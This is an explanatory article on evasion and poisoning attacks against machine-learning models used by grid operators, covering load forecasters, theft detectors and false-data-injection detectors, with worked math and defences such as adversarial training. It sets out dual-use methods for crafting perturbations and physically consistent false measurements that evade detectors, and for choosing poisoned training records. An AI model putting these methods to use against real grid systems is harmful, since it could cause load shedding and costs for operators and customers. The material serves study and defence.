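# Evasion and poisoning attacks on machine-learning models in power systems, and why poisoning lasts until retraining

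## How power systems use machine learning, and where it can be attacked

Bulk electricity is expensive to store, so grid operators have to match generation to demand minute by minute. This requires forecasts, measurements and many calculations, and machine learning now does some of this work. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose output depends on internal numbers called weights (or parameters). A training procedure sets these weights from examples.

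An evasion attack alters the input to a trained machine-learning model so that its output is wrong. A poisoning attack alters the training examples so that training produces different weights. Because those weights stay in the model, the effect of poisoning can outlast the attacker's access.

### A load forecaster, from archive to control room

Load forecasting predicts how much electricity customers will draw. Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, calls it the most successful application of machine learning in grid operations. Zheng is chief technologist at ISO New England (ISO-NE), which has used neural networks to forecast load up to seven days ahead for more than twenty years. ISO-NE aims for an average error of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August.

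PJM (2023), which operates a large grid in the eastern United States, uses its forecast to decide a day ahead which power stations to start, and to approve requests to take generators and lines out of service. A forecast that is much too low could leave too few stations ready.

The load forecaster is trained on an archive of past hours. For each hour, the archive holds the inputs the model uses to make its forecast and a label, which is the correct answer, here the load that meters recorded. New York's grid operator, NYISO, buys hourly temperature, wind speed, cloud cover, dew point and wet-bulb temperature from a weather vendor and combines them with past load in each of eleven zones. PJM adds the day of the week and a flag for holidays.

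Training looks for weights that reproduce the labels from the inputs. Write $x_i$ for the inputs of hour $i$, $y_i$ for its label and $f_w(x_i)$ for the forecast that the model gives with weights $w$. A loss function measures how wrong the forecasts are, commonly as the average squared error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_w(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

A neural network's training algorithm starts from initial weights, calculates which small change to each would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. NYISO pairs its neural network with linear regressions, whose loss-minimising weights can be found in a single calculation using ordinary least squares.

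In PJM's records, each extra degree Fahrenheit on the hottest weekdays went with about 2,600 megawatts of additional load. In a linear model that predicts hot-day load from temperature, that figure would be a weight. A neural network spreads the same relationship over many weights, so it is harder for an engineer to read off.

The model then enters service. During this stage, called run time, its weights normally stay fixed and it receives inputs for hours that have not happened yet. NYISO's system produces up to 168 hourly forecasts, covering the current day and the next six. People still check and adjust forecasts. Under ISO-NE's written procedure *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), a forecaster prepares one forecast by 05:30 and another by 09:30, and a colleague reviews the result each day. PJM's dispatchers adjust the forecast throughout their shifts. Such checks should catch an absurd number,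 but a wrong number that looks plausible is harder to catch.

Grid operators keep retraining their models after putting them into service because demand changes as customers install solar panels and buy new equipment. PJM retrains its neural networks routinely, and NYISO re-estimates its day-ahead models before each June. Every refit uses archived data, so whether it removes the effect of altered data or renews it depends largely on whether the altered data is still in the archive.

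### Other models and their data

Forecasting models have been in service longest on the grid, but researchers also attack several other types. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages 90% of Texas's electric load, lists theft detection, fault classification and optimal power flow among the possible uses. ERCOT reported that it was running or building a narrower set of tools, which forecast battery charge and large flexible loads and look for anomalies in market prices.

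An electricity-theft detector reads a customer's consumption history and classifies the customer as "theft" or "honest". Its labels are harder to obtain than a forecaster's because a meter cannot record whether someone has bypassed it. The labels come from inspections or from thefts that researchers simulate.

In a false data injection attack, an attacker falsifies grid measurements to mislead operators or software. A detector takes a set of measurements from one moment and classifies it as genuine or falsified. Utilities have few recorded attacks, so here too the falsified training examples are mostly synthetic.

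Event classifiers use a short recording from a line or substation to identify an event, such as a short circuit, a routine switching operation or an intrusion. Similar models predict whether voltage will remain stable after a disturbance, as in *QSTAformer* (2025). Others recognise defects in power quality. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) attacks these power-quality models and intrusion detectors.

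An optimization proxy is a neural network trained to imitate a slow solver and replace it. The solver calculates optimal power flow, the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within the grid's physical limits. ERCOT says the security-constrained version, which also allows for equipment failures, is so demanding that it has to limit the studies it runs in real time, and suggests that machine learning could speed them up. The proxy's training inputs are grid conditions and the labels are the solver's own answers, so an engineer can generate as many examples as computing time allows.

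These models use a handful of data sources, most of them described in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues, 2024). Remote terminal units collect readings from field sensors and send them to the control centre's supervisory system (SCADA). Phasor measurement units record voltage, current and frequency at high resolution, using a shared clock so that engineers can compare distant points on the grid. Smart meters report customers' consumption. Weather data usually comes from outside companies. PJM averages forecasts from three vendors, weighted by performance, and ISO-NE (2023) receives information from National Weather Service stations through third parties. Simulators supply data missing from historical records, including examples of rare faults and attacks.

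ERCOT's archives hold meter readings, SCADA and phasor data, vendors' data and submissions from market participants. This matters for security because much of the data a model learns from originates outside the control centre, in customers' meters or other companies' computers. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous input data, and found that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. Those were mistakes in a market system, not attacks on a training archive, but six months is long enough for a model to be retrained on a bad record before anyone notices it.

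### Evasion and poisoning defined

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides a predictive model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. Deployment corresponds to run time, which other papers call test time or inference.

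In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input at run time to change the model's prediction, exploiting the model's weights without altering them. Poisoning takes place during training, when the attacker may insert or modify examples or change their labels. In what the taxonomy calls model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the weights or with the updates that produce them. Model poisoning arises mainly where a supplier provides the model, and in federated learning, where participants keep their data and send only model updates to a server.

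A simplified forecaster shows the difference. Suppose its only weight for hot days is 2,600 megawatts per degree. An attacker who makes tomorrow's temperature forecast three degrees too low makes the load forecast 7,800 megawatts too low. (If the operator averaged three vendors' forecasts equally, an attacker controlling one would have to shift it by nine degrees to move the average by three, which someone might well notice.) Once the operator repairs the weather feed, the next forecast is right again. Suppose instead that the attacker lowers the recorded loads of past hot days, so that training produces a weight of 2,000 megawatts per degree. The forecast is then 6,000 megawatts too low on any day ten degrees into the hot range, even if every input that day is accurate.

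A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the attacker plants training examples that tie a chosen pattern, the trigger, to a chosen output. The model then behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and run-time data.

The two stages can overlap. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024), a survey of 34 papers, includes "test-time poisoning", which targets models that keep adjusting their weights in service. For such a model, a falsified reading is both an input and a training example. Ordinary retraining causes the same overlap more slowly. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors for industrial plants, which operators often retrain on operating data to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An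 attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected, so that the retrained detector later accepts the real attack as normal. The attacker doesn't need to break into the archive, because the plant's own data collection adds the false readings to it. Both attacks count as poisoning because they change the model's weights, regardless of the stage at which the false reading arrived.

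### What the attacker knows and wants

Experiments also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data and everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how the model works and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere in between. For example, they may know the architecture but not the weights.

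Specialists disagree about which of these is realistic. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. *QSTAformer* leaves them out, citing "their limited threat level in power systems", and treats the gray box as the realistic case. The two sources probably consider different kinds of system. Cloud companies let customers query their models, but outsiders normally can't query a forecasting model inside a control room. Partial knowledge of that model may be easy to get, however. Federal rules require NYISO to post the assumptions behind its load forecasts, and its public description names the types of model, the zones and the weather variables.

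In the survey by Sánchez and colleagues, 20 of the 34 papers test a white-box attacker and only seven test a gray-box one, although the survey describes gray-box conditions as more common in practice. White-box results are useful for measuring the worst case, but they give little indication of how likely it is. Gray-box attackers usually train a substitute model and rely on attacks that work against it also working against the real one. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) uses this method against decision trees, and its substitute is a neural network trained on the same data as the target. This gives the attacker generous access to data. Sánchez and colleagues make the general point that such methods assume the attacker has data similar to the victim's.

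Knowledge of the model is also distinct from access. For example, the quantum benchmark includes a poisoning test that flips 5, 10 or 20% of the training labels at random, which requires the ability to change the labels but no knowledge of the model.

An attacker's simplest aim is to make the model so unreliable that operators stop using it, which Vassilev and colleagues class as an attack on availability. Poisoning of this kind tends to show up in routine accuracy figures, which PJM's forecasting team reviews daily. An attacker may instead want a specific error, such as an under-forecast on one critical afternoon or a detector's acceptance of one falsified measurement. Poisoning for a specific error can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. A backdoor also lets the attacker choose when the error occurs. A backdoored theft detector might perform well on every test its owner runs and still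 clear any customer whose readings contain the trigger. NIST's taxonomy also covers attacks that extract private information, but these do not make a grid model's output wrong.

### How both relate to false data injection

False data injection predates the concern with machine learning and does not require a learning model. A control centre takes more measurements than it needs and uses state estimation to find the grid condition that fits them best. In a simplified linear form, the measurements are $z = Hx + e$, where $x$ is the true state, $H$ describes the network and $e$ is noise. If $\hat{x}$ is the estimate, bad-data detection raises an alarm when the mismatch $z - H\hat{x}$ is too large. An attacker who knows $H$ and controls enough meters can add false data of the form $Hc$ to the measurements. This shifts the estimate by $c$ but does not trigger an alarm, because the mismatch does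 not change.

Utilities and researchers adopted learning-based detectors partly to catch injections like this, and the detectors then became targets too. To get past one, an attacker combines false data injection with evasion, which is harder than fooling an image classifier. According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), the altered measurements must evade the model, stay consistent with the physical laws of the grid, and keep most of the original attack's physical effect.

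Papers use these terms inconsistently. Sánchez and colleagues call adversarial attacks "a refined form of False Data Injection", and Sánchez Collado repeats the idea, explicitly including poisoning. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) first divides adversarial attacks into poisoning and evasion, but then uses the general term to mean only evasion. Readers may therefore assume that results about "adversarial attacks" apply to poisoning when they concern only evasion.

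The terms are clearer if "false data injection" refers to the falsified measurement, and "evasion" and "poisoning" refer to what happens to a model. A false meter reading that misleads only a state estimator is false data injection, but neither evasion nor poisoning. If the same reading is fed to a trained load forecaster, it is also evasion. If it stays in the archive and shifts the forecaster's weights when the model is next retrained, it is poisoning as well. Poisoning can also happen without any false grid measurement, for example when a clerk changes "theft" to "honest" in the utility inspection records used to train a theft detector.

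## Evasion: altering the input of a trained model

An evasion attacker adjusts the input of a trained forecaster, leaving its weights fixed, until the error is large. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) point out in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* that this is the reverse of training, in which an engineer adjusts the weights on fixed data until the error is small. The attacker can therefore use the mathematics of training.

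Papers on evasion usually write $\theta$ for the weights, which the previous section called $w$. If $x$ is the genuine input, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss on this one input, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\right)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough to escape notice. It can cap the largest change to any one number, the average change, or how many numbers the attacker alters. Chen, Tan and Zhang capped the largest change, so no temperature could move by more than a few degrees.

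### How the gradient gives the direction

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list with one entry for each input number. Entry $g_k$ is the rate at which the loss rises as input $k$ increases. For small changes,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_k g_k\,\delta_k$$

If each $\delta_k$ can be at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction, this sum is largest when every input moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, so $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. This single step is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers first used against image classifiers.

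In one example, a linear load forecaster adds 2,600 megawatts for each degree of temperature and subtracts 50 (an invented figure) for each mile per hour of wind. An attacker who can change each input by one unit can cut the forecast by 2,650 megawatts by lowering the temperature and raising the wind speed. One step is enough because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient varies with the input, so attackers usually take several small steps, recalculate the gradient after each, and move any input that has passed its cap back to the cap.

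Repeated steps don't always find the worst change to the input. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (Xu and Teng, 2023) rewrites the problem for a small neural network built from linear pieces, so that a standard optimization solver can find the worst change.

Forecasting adds a difficulty that image classification lacks, because the attacker doesn't yet know tomorrow's load, $y$. Chen, Tan and Zhang therefore left $y$ out and pushed the forecast as far up or down as possible. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Clemens Kortmann and Eike Cramer replaced $y$ with the model's own forecast plus a little random noise.

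### Attacking without the weights

Calculating the gradient exactly requires the weights. An attacker who can submit inputs and read the outputs can estimate it instead, by nudging one input up and then down by a small amount $h$ and comparing the two forecasts:

$$\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial x_k} \approx \frac{f_\theta(x+h e_k)-f_\theta(x-h e_k)}{2h}$$

Here $e_k$ is a list of zeros with a one in position $k$. Each input number requires two queries, so attacking a forecaster that reads 100 temperatures takes 200 queries per step. Chen, Tan and Zhang justify assuming query access by pointing to companies that sell forecasting as a service.

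Gray-box attackers usually take the other route and calculate the gradient on a substitute model. The altered input often misleads the real model too. This property is called transferability, and Chen, Tan and Zhang say the theoretical reason for it remains an open question. They gave their attacker the same training data as the target model, and acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack.

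Attacks calculated on a substitute model can also fail to transfer. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, attacked a detector made of 300 decision trees, which has no usable gradient. They scored it by macro-F1, the average over all classes of a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. On a scale where a perfect detector scores 1, the detector fell from 0.96 on clean data to 0.80 under an attack calculated on a substitute neural network, but random changes within the same limit lowered the score about as much, to 0.79. An attacker who could query the deployed detector lowered it to 0.67, so access to the detector's outputs helped more against this type of model than a substitute did.

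### From altered temperatures to load shedding

Chen, Tan and Zhang trained three neural networks on hourly Swiss load from January 2015 to May 2017 and temperature forecasts for the main cities, keeping a fifth of the data for testing and validation. The attacker could raise or lower any temperature by up to 4°F. Researchers still cite the experiment as an early demonstration that altered weather data could disrupt grid operations.

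| Forecaster | Average error, clean data | Error, substitute-model attack | Error, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Even with temperature changes limited to 1°F, the attack moved some hourly forecasts by more than 500 megawatts, on a system whose load is normally between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. A real one-degree change in the weather would probably move demand much less. The attack has a larger effect because it can raise some temperatures and lower others, in the combination the network is most sensitive to.

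The forecasts then went into a simulated power system with seven generators and 11,900 megawatts of capacity. A day-ahead program chose which generators to start, and a second program tried to meet the actual load with them. When the attacker raised the forecast, the system started generators it didn't need. On some days the extra cost reached four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

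Lowering the forecast did more harm. Over ten weeks of test data, the scheduled generators could not meet demand on 27% of days under the substitute-model attack and 31% under the query attack, so the simulation cut off some customers (load shedding). Demand rose faster than the generators could increase their output on 90% of days under the first attack and 86% under the second.

These percentages come from a simulation in which nobody notices or corrects the error. The simulation keeps a reserve of only 3% of forecast demand, and, unlike at PJM, no dispatcher revises the forecast during the day. Chen, Tan and Zhang also give no comparable rates for days with clean forecasts, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures the attack caused. The forecasting result is stronger evidence than the load-shedding result because it needs fewer assumptions about how people respond.

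A follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added transmission lines, using standard test grids with 14 and 118 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect). The attacker knew the network but could falsify only some local forecasts, and chose the ones that would do the most damage. In the 14-bus grid, the attack caused load shedding with high probability.

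### Newer tests on forecasts

Recent studies examine how wrong forecasts affect particular decisions. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, study the hours after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages. Demand surges as equipment restarts all at once, then falls, and small local generators have to meet it. The attack alters only the few weather inputs with the largest gradients, which makes it harder to detect than a change to every input. On a modified 123-bus distribution feeder, such changes made some restoration stages infeasible because the available generation could not match the load or could not increase quickly enough. An error that a fully running grid could absorb may matter more during restoration, when there is little spare generation.

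Kortmann and Cramer attacked a model that forecasts German day-ahead electricity prices from inputs that include forecasts of load, wind and solar generation. They trained the model on data from 2023 and 2024 and tested it on November 2024. A simulated factory used the price forecasts to move its production to cheap hours. Without an attack, this cut the factory's electricity cost by 3.2% to 8.3%, depending on its spare capacity.

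They compared two attacks. One made the forecast as wrong as possible, and mostly shifted the whole day's prices up or down. The other aimed at a mirror image of the day's prices, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack produced forecast errors two to three times larger, but the mirror attack cost the factory more, because a factory choosing its cheapest hours makes the same choice if every price changes by the same amount. In Chen, Tan and Zhang's simulation, by contrast, the level of the forecast mattered because it determined how many generators started. Average forecast error is therefore a poor guide to harm unless one knows how the forecast will be used.

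Kortmann and Cramer judged by eye that changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation could go unnoticed. Within that limit, the factory kept about 90% of its savings. Changes five times larger wiped out the savings of the most flexible factories under the mirror attack, but also caused visible jumps in the wind forecast. They also removed physically impossible changes, such as solar generation at night and negative wind output. In some cases, this eliminated much of the first attack's effect.

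Weather data is also hard to alter plausibly because neighbouring places have similar weather. *FABLE* (2025), which attacks weather-forecasting models, notes that earlier work on energy forecasts mostly applied standard gradient methods to weather inputs and ignored this spatial pattern. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) disputes the assumption in studies of renewable-energy forecasts that the attacker can directly change the forecasts or the historical generation data. It proposes corrupting the observations that weather models take in, and shows that small changes to them can alter forecasts of extreme weather from models like GenCast, Google DeepMind's AI forecaster. A grid operator would then receive the false temperature from a vendor whose own systems are intact.

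### Measurements that have to obey power flow

No physical law ties one pixel of a photograph to the next. Grid measurements are different, because the voltages and flows at one point determine much of what sensors elsewhere should read. The previous section showed that false data of the form $Hc$ passes bad-data detection, because some possible state of the grid would produce it. Any other change can be split into two parts,

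$$\delta = Hc + r$$

where $r$ is the part that no grid state explains. Only $r$ adds to the mismatch that triggers the alarm. An attack that follows the detector's gradient will normally contain some of both. In one of the grids that Hoque and colleagues simulated, 27 state variables determine 72 measurements, so near any given operating point there are only 27 independent directions in which an attacker can move the measurements without adding to the mismatch.

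The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* compares the fast gradient sign method's performance against an image classifier and a detector of false data injection. A stronger perturbation soon fools the image classifier while hardly changing the picture, but with grid measurements the success rate stays low as the mismatch grows, and the attack triggers the bad-data alarm before it becomes effective.

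Physical constraints defeat attacks borrowed directly from image recognition, but an attacker can account for them by searching over $c$ instead of over the measurements. Hoque and colleagues tested this on a 14-bus grid against a decision-tree detector trained on genuine and falsified measurements. Their search tried random variations of $c$, kept the one the detector rated least suspicious, and repeated this for eight rounds. It cut the detector's macro-F1 from 0.97 to 0.33. In a harder version, some lines had no meters and the attacker had to maintain a chosen error in the operator's estimate. The detector still caught only 26% of the falsified measurements.

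That search used a linear approximation of power flow, but control centres normally use the full nonlinear equations. Hoque and colleagues found that a check based on the nonlinear equations kept flagging attacks designed with the linear model until the attacker knew at least about half of the network's layout. In a related test, attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to catch because they made large changes that were inconsistent with each other.

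An attacker may not need stolen documents to learn the layout. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) trains a generative model on past sensor readings to learn how power and voltage move together, and alters only the channels that the attacker controls. Its false data evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84% of the time on average, although the attacker had no access to any of them. The false data also evaded two conventional bad-data tests 83% and 86% of the time.

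Falsified measurements also have to change plausibly over time. Hoque and colleagues tested a monitor that predicts the grid's next state and flags deviations from its prediction. It caught sudden false shifts, but on the 14-bus grid it detected only 10% of attacks that introduced the error very slowly. A second monitor, which had learned the usual patterns among the grid's states, caught all 50 of these slow attacks, but only 48% on a 118-bus grid.

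### Are the published attacks realistic?

Intrusion detectors that read network traffic raise a similar problem. They work on features, which are summary figures such as packets per second or average packet length. Many studies change these figures directly, as if each could vary independently, but a real attacker can change them only through the packets they send. The altered figures may match no possible traffic, or may match traffic that no longer carries out the attack.

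In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek make this objection and add that many studies assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the detector or unlimited attempts. They worry that unrealistic results lead defenders to spend money on hypothetical problems. They point out that fooling the model does not guarantee a successful attack on a real network.

The attacker in the study is an insider with administrative access who knows which features the detector uses but not which algorithm. The insider trains substitute models on one half of a dataset from a power-system testbed, and the defender trains on the other half. The best detector, a collection of decision trees built with XGBoost, classified 94.6% of clean examples correctly. Small gradient-sign changes to the inputs reduced this to 88.0%, and a method that concentrates on the most influential features reduced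 it to 70.9%.

The attacker's assumed knowledge is more believable here than in a white-box test, although few attackers have an administrator's access. Mutua and colleagues' own objection applies to their inputs, because they describe no check that the altered readings still agree with power flow. Of the dataset's 128 features, 116 are readings from phasor measurement units, and a control centre's bad-data detection might catch some of the altered ones.

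Unconstrained tests are still useful as a worst case, which is how Hoque and colleagues present theirs. A detector that holds up when the attacker can change its inputs freely should also hold up against a real attacker working within the same limits. Their detector's score fell to 0.34 when the attacker could alter both physical and network features. A low score in such a test does not show whether anyone could produce those inputs on a real grid.

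Hoque and colleagues tested their detector on recorded traffic in IEC 104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. The detector read only the structure and timing of messages. It caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages, but only 11% of those that changed a reported value. The attackers had not optimized anything against the detector. It missed the changed values because it never read that part of the message, and retraining on the same features would not fix that.

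### Adversarial training

The main defence puts the attacker's problem inside the training procedure:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\right)$$

For each training example, the algorithm searches for the change that most increases the loss under the current weights. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example, keeping the correct label. The search must be repeated throughout training because the worst change for the old weights may be harmless for the new ones. The altered examples change the weights, as in poisoning, but the model's owner chooses them and gives them correct labels.

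The repeated search is slow. Tang, Jiao and colleagues set out this formula for load forecasting in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning* and propose a much quicker method. They alter the training inputs once, before training starts, by multiplying randomly chosen values by a range of factors. This prepares the model more for crude errors than for an attacker who adapts to the model.

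Xu and Teng tested adversarial training on four years of hourly load data from a metropolitan area. Their attacker blocks any of six weather readings instead of changing them, which is easier for someone who has intercepted the connection, and the forecasting software fills each gap with zero or an average value. Blocking three readings was usually the most damaging choice, even when the attacker could block all six. Adversarial training generally cut the resulting shifts in the forecast by more than half, but it raised the average error on clean test data from 6.07% to between 6.88% and 6.95%, depending on how the software filled the gaps during training.

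That loss of accuracy would affect an operator every day, including days without an attack. Kortmann and Cramer cite earlier studies of solar and wind forecasts that found the same trade-off. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, which these experiments cannot establish.

To defend against their power-flow attack, Hoque and colleagues added physically feasible false data to the training set, including examples that had already evaded the detector. The detector then caught 53% of falsified measurements, up from 26%, but its macro-F1 on clean data fell from 0.89 to 0.84. The method worked considerably better than adversarial training that ignored the physics.

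They also tried randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. Against the attacker who could query the detector, smoothing improved macro-F1 from 0.67 to 0.80, but the detector then raised false alarms on 9.1% of normal half-second windows. On continuous traffic, that would be one false alarm every five or six seconds, too many for any control room to follow up.

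The benefit of adversarial training can vary with the type of model. In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri study detectors that predict a household's electricity use from the previous 60 readings and flag large departures from the prediction. Their attacker takes over air conditioners, water heaters and car chargers and switches them on together, so the meter readings are accurate and would pass any data check. Ordinary neural networks sometimes predicted an even higher load after a surge, and failed to flag a jump of 50 kilowatts. Adversarial training improved the simplest network's detection performance by 70% but made some of the others worse, and some attacks still went undetected.

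Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) take a different approach in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*. They replace a single detector with a pool of neural networks, which adds randomness to the boundary between genuine and false data, so an attacker can't rely on a perturbation that worked against one fixed model. In simulations, the pool detected up to 94.2% of false data designed to evade detection, and more than 99% when the operator also made deliberate physical changes to the grid.

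## Poisoning: how altered data changes the weights

A well-optimized poisoning attack is harder to calculate than an evasion attack, which targets a model that already exists. The poisoning attacker has to choose the data before training and anticipate the weights that the operator's training procedure will produce from it, although some crude forms of poisoning need no calculation.

### Two nested problems

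Write $D$ for the clean training data, $D_p$ for the poisoned data and $D_{\text{later}}$ for the data the model will meet in service. If $L$ of a dataset means the average loss over it, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{later}},\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*\in\arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D\cup D_p,\,\theta)$$

The part after "where" is ordinary training. The operator doesn't know that some records are false and looks for the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker looks for the poisoned data $D_p$ that makes those weights perform worst after training. In practice, $D_p$ is limited by factors such as how many records the attacker can reach and how far each record can change before it looks suspicious.

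Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimization sits inside another. In *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compare it with the evasion problem, which has no inner optimization because the weights are fixed. The attacker can't see the later data, so they test candidate poison on a sample that they hope resembles it.

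The outer goal can change while the inner one stays the same. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, give a version for an attacker who wants particular errors and otherwise normal behaviour:

$$\min_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{ordinary}},\theta^*)+L(D_{\text{target}},\theta^*)$$

The target set holds the chosen cases, labelled with the wrong answers that the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on everything else. Some attackers instead try to make the model slower and use more energy. Cinà's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, studies this "sponge" poisoning. Such an attack could matter for an optimization proxy, which is used for its speed.

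### One false label among four

A forecaster with a single weight is small enough to train by hand. Let $x$ be the temperature in degrees above some threshold and $y$ the extra load in megawatts, with the model $y = wx$. The archive holds four records, written as $(x, y)$: (1, 10), (2, 20), (3, 30) and (4, 40). Training minimizes the sum of $(wx-y)^2$, and setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives

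$$w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{10+40+90+160}{1+4+9+16}=\frac{300}{30}=10$$

The attacker changes the last label from 40 to 80. The numerator rises to 460 and the weight to 15.33. On a day three degrees above the threshold, the forecast is 46 megawatts instead of 30, even though the temperature reading is accurate. The error recurs on every such day until the operator retrains the model without the false label.

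An evasion attacker who raised one day's input from 3 to 4 would change only that day's forecast, to 40 megawatts, and leave the weight at 10.

Training on the false record also makes it harder to spot, because the line shifts toward it. The false record is 40 megawatts from the original line but only 18.7 megawatts from the poisoned one. The unaltered record at three degrees is now 16 megawatts from the line, so an engineer who looked only at the finished model's errors could have trouble telling which of the two records was false.

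*A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes a larger version of this attack. The attacker raises a randomly chosen share of the historical loads used to train Tao's vanilla benchmark, a standard linear regression for load forecasting. Each chosen load is raised by the same fixed percentage. Models trained on such data often overestimate demand. This is because the weights of a least-squares model that uses past loads only as labels are a linear function of those labels, so raising a random 30% of the labels by 50% raises every weight by 15% on average.

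### A formula without the training step

Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning*, who argue that grid researchers have neglected poisoning, write one formula for both kinds of attack:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

They explain that a poisoning attacker adds $\delta$ to the training data and an evasion attacker adds it at run time. But the weights $\theta$ in the formula do not depend on $\delta$, so the formula describes evasion and leaves out the inner training step that distinguishes poisoning.

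Applying the formula unchanged to training data can mislead, because a record that the present model fits badly will not necessarily distort the next model. In the four-point forecaster, suppose the attacker can lower one recorded temperature by a degree. Moving the first record from 1 to 0 makes the existing model miss its label by 10 megawatts, and so does moving the last record from 4 to 3, so the formula gives both changes the same score. After retraining, the first change leaves the weight at exactly 10, because a record at zero degrees has no effect on the slope. The second raises the weight to 260/23, or about 11.3.

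Adversarial training also nests one problem inside another, but the operator moves first, choosing weights knowing that an attacker will respond to them. In poisoning, the attacker moves first and chooses data with the operator's response in mind. The missing step doesn't affect the literature review by Agah and colleagues, because the review depends on which papers exist, but it would matter to anyone who used the formula to design a poisoning experiment.

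### How far one record moves the weights

An attacker who could alter only a few records would want to know which ones affect the model most. Retraining the model to test each candidate record would be slow. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) revived a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s that estimates each record's effect without retraining.

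If the attacker replaces a record $z$ with an altered record $z'$ in a training set of $n$ records, the weights change by approximately

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\Big(\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is taken with respect to the weights, whereas an evasion attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input. The weight gradient measures how much a record's loss changes when each weight changes slightly. The Hessian matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ converts the gradient into a change in the weights.

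In the four-point forecaster, a record's gradient is $2x(wx-y)$ and $H$ is 15. All four gradients are zero at first because the line fits perfectly. Raising the last label from 40 to 80 makes that record's gradient $2\times4\times(40-80)=-320$, so the formula predicts that the weight will rise by $320/(4\times15)=5.33$. This matches the true change exactly because the loss is quadratic and $H$ does not depend on the labels. Raising the first record's label by the same 40 would have raised the weight by only 1.33.

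The formula ignores the fact that changing the inputs also changes $H$. When the last record moves from 4 to 3, the predicted rise is 1.0 and the true rise is 1.3. If the attacker also moves the third record from 3 to 2, the predicted rise is 1.67 and the true rise is 2.78. The estimate thus gets worse as the attacker changes more records. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, make the same point about removing groups of training records, and add a second-order correction that improves the estimates for linear models.

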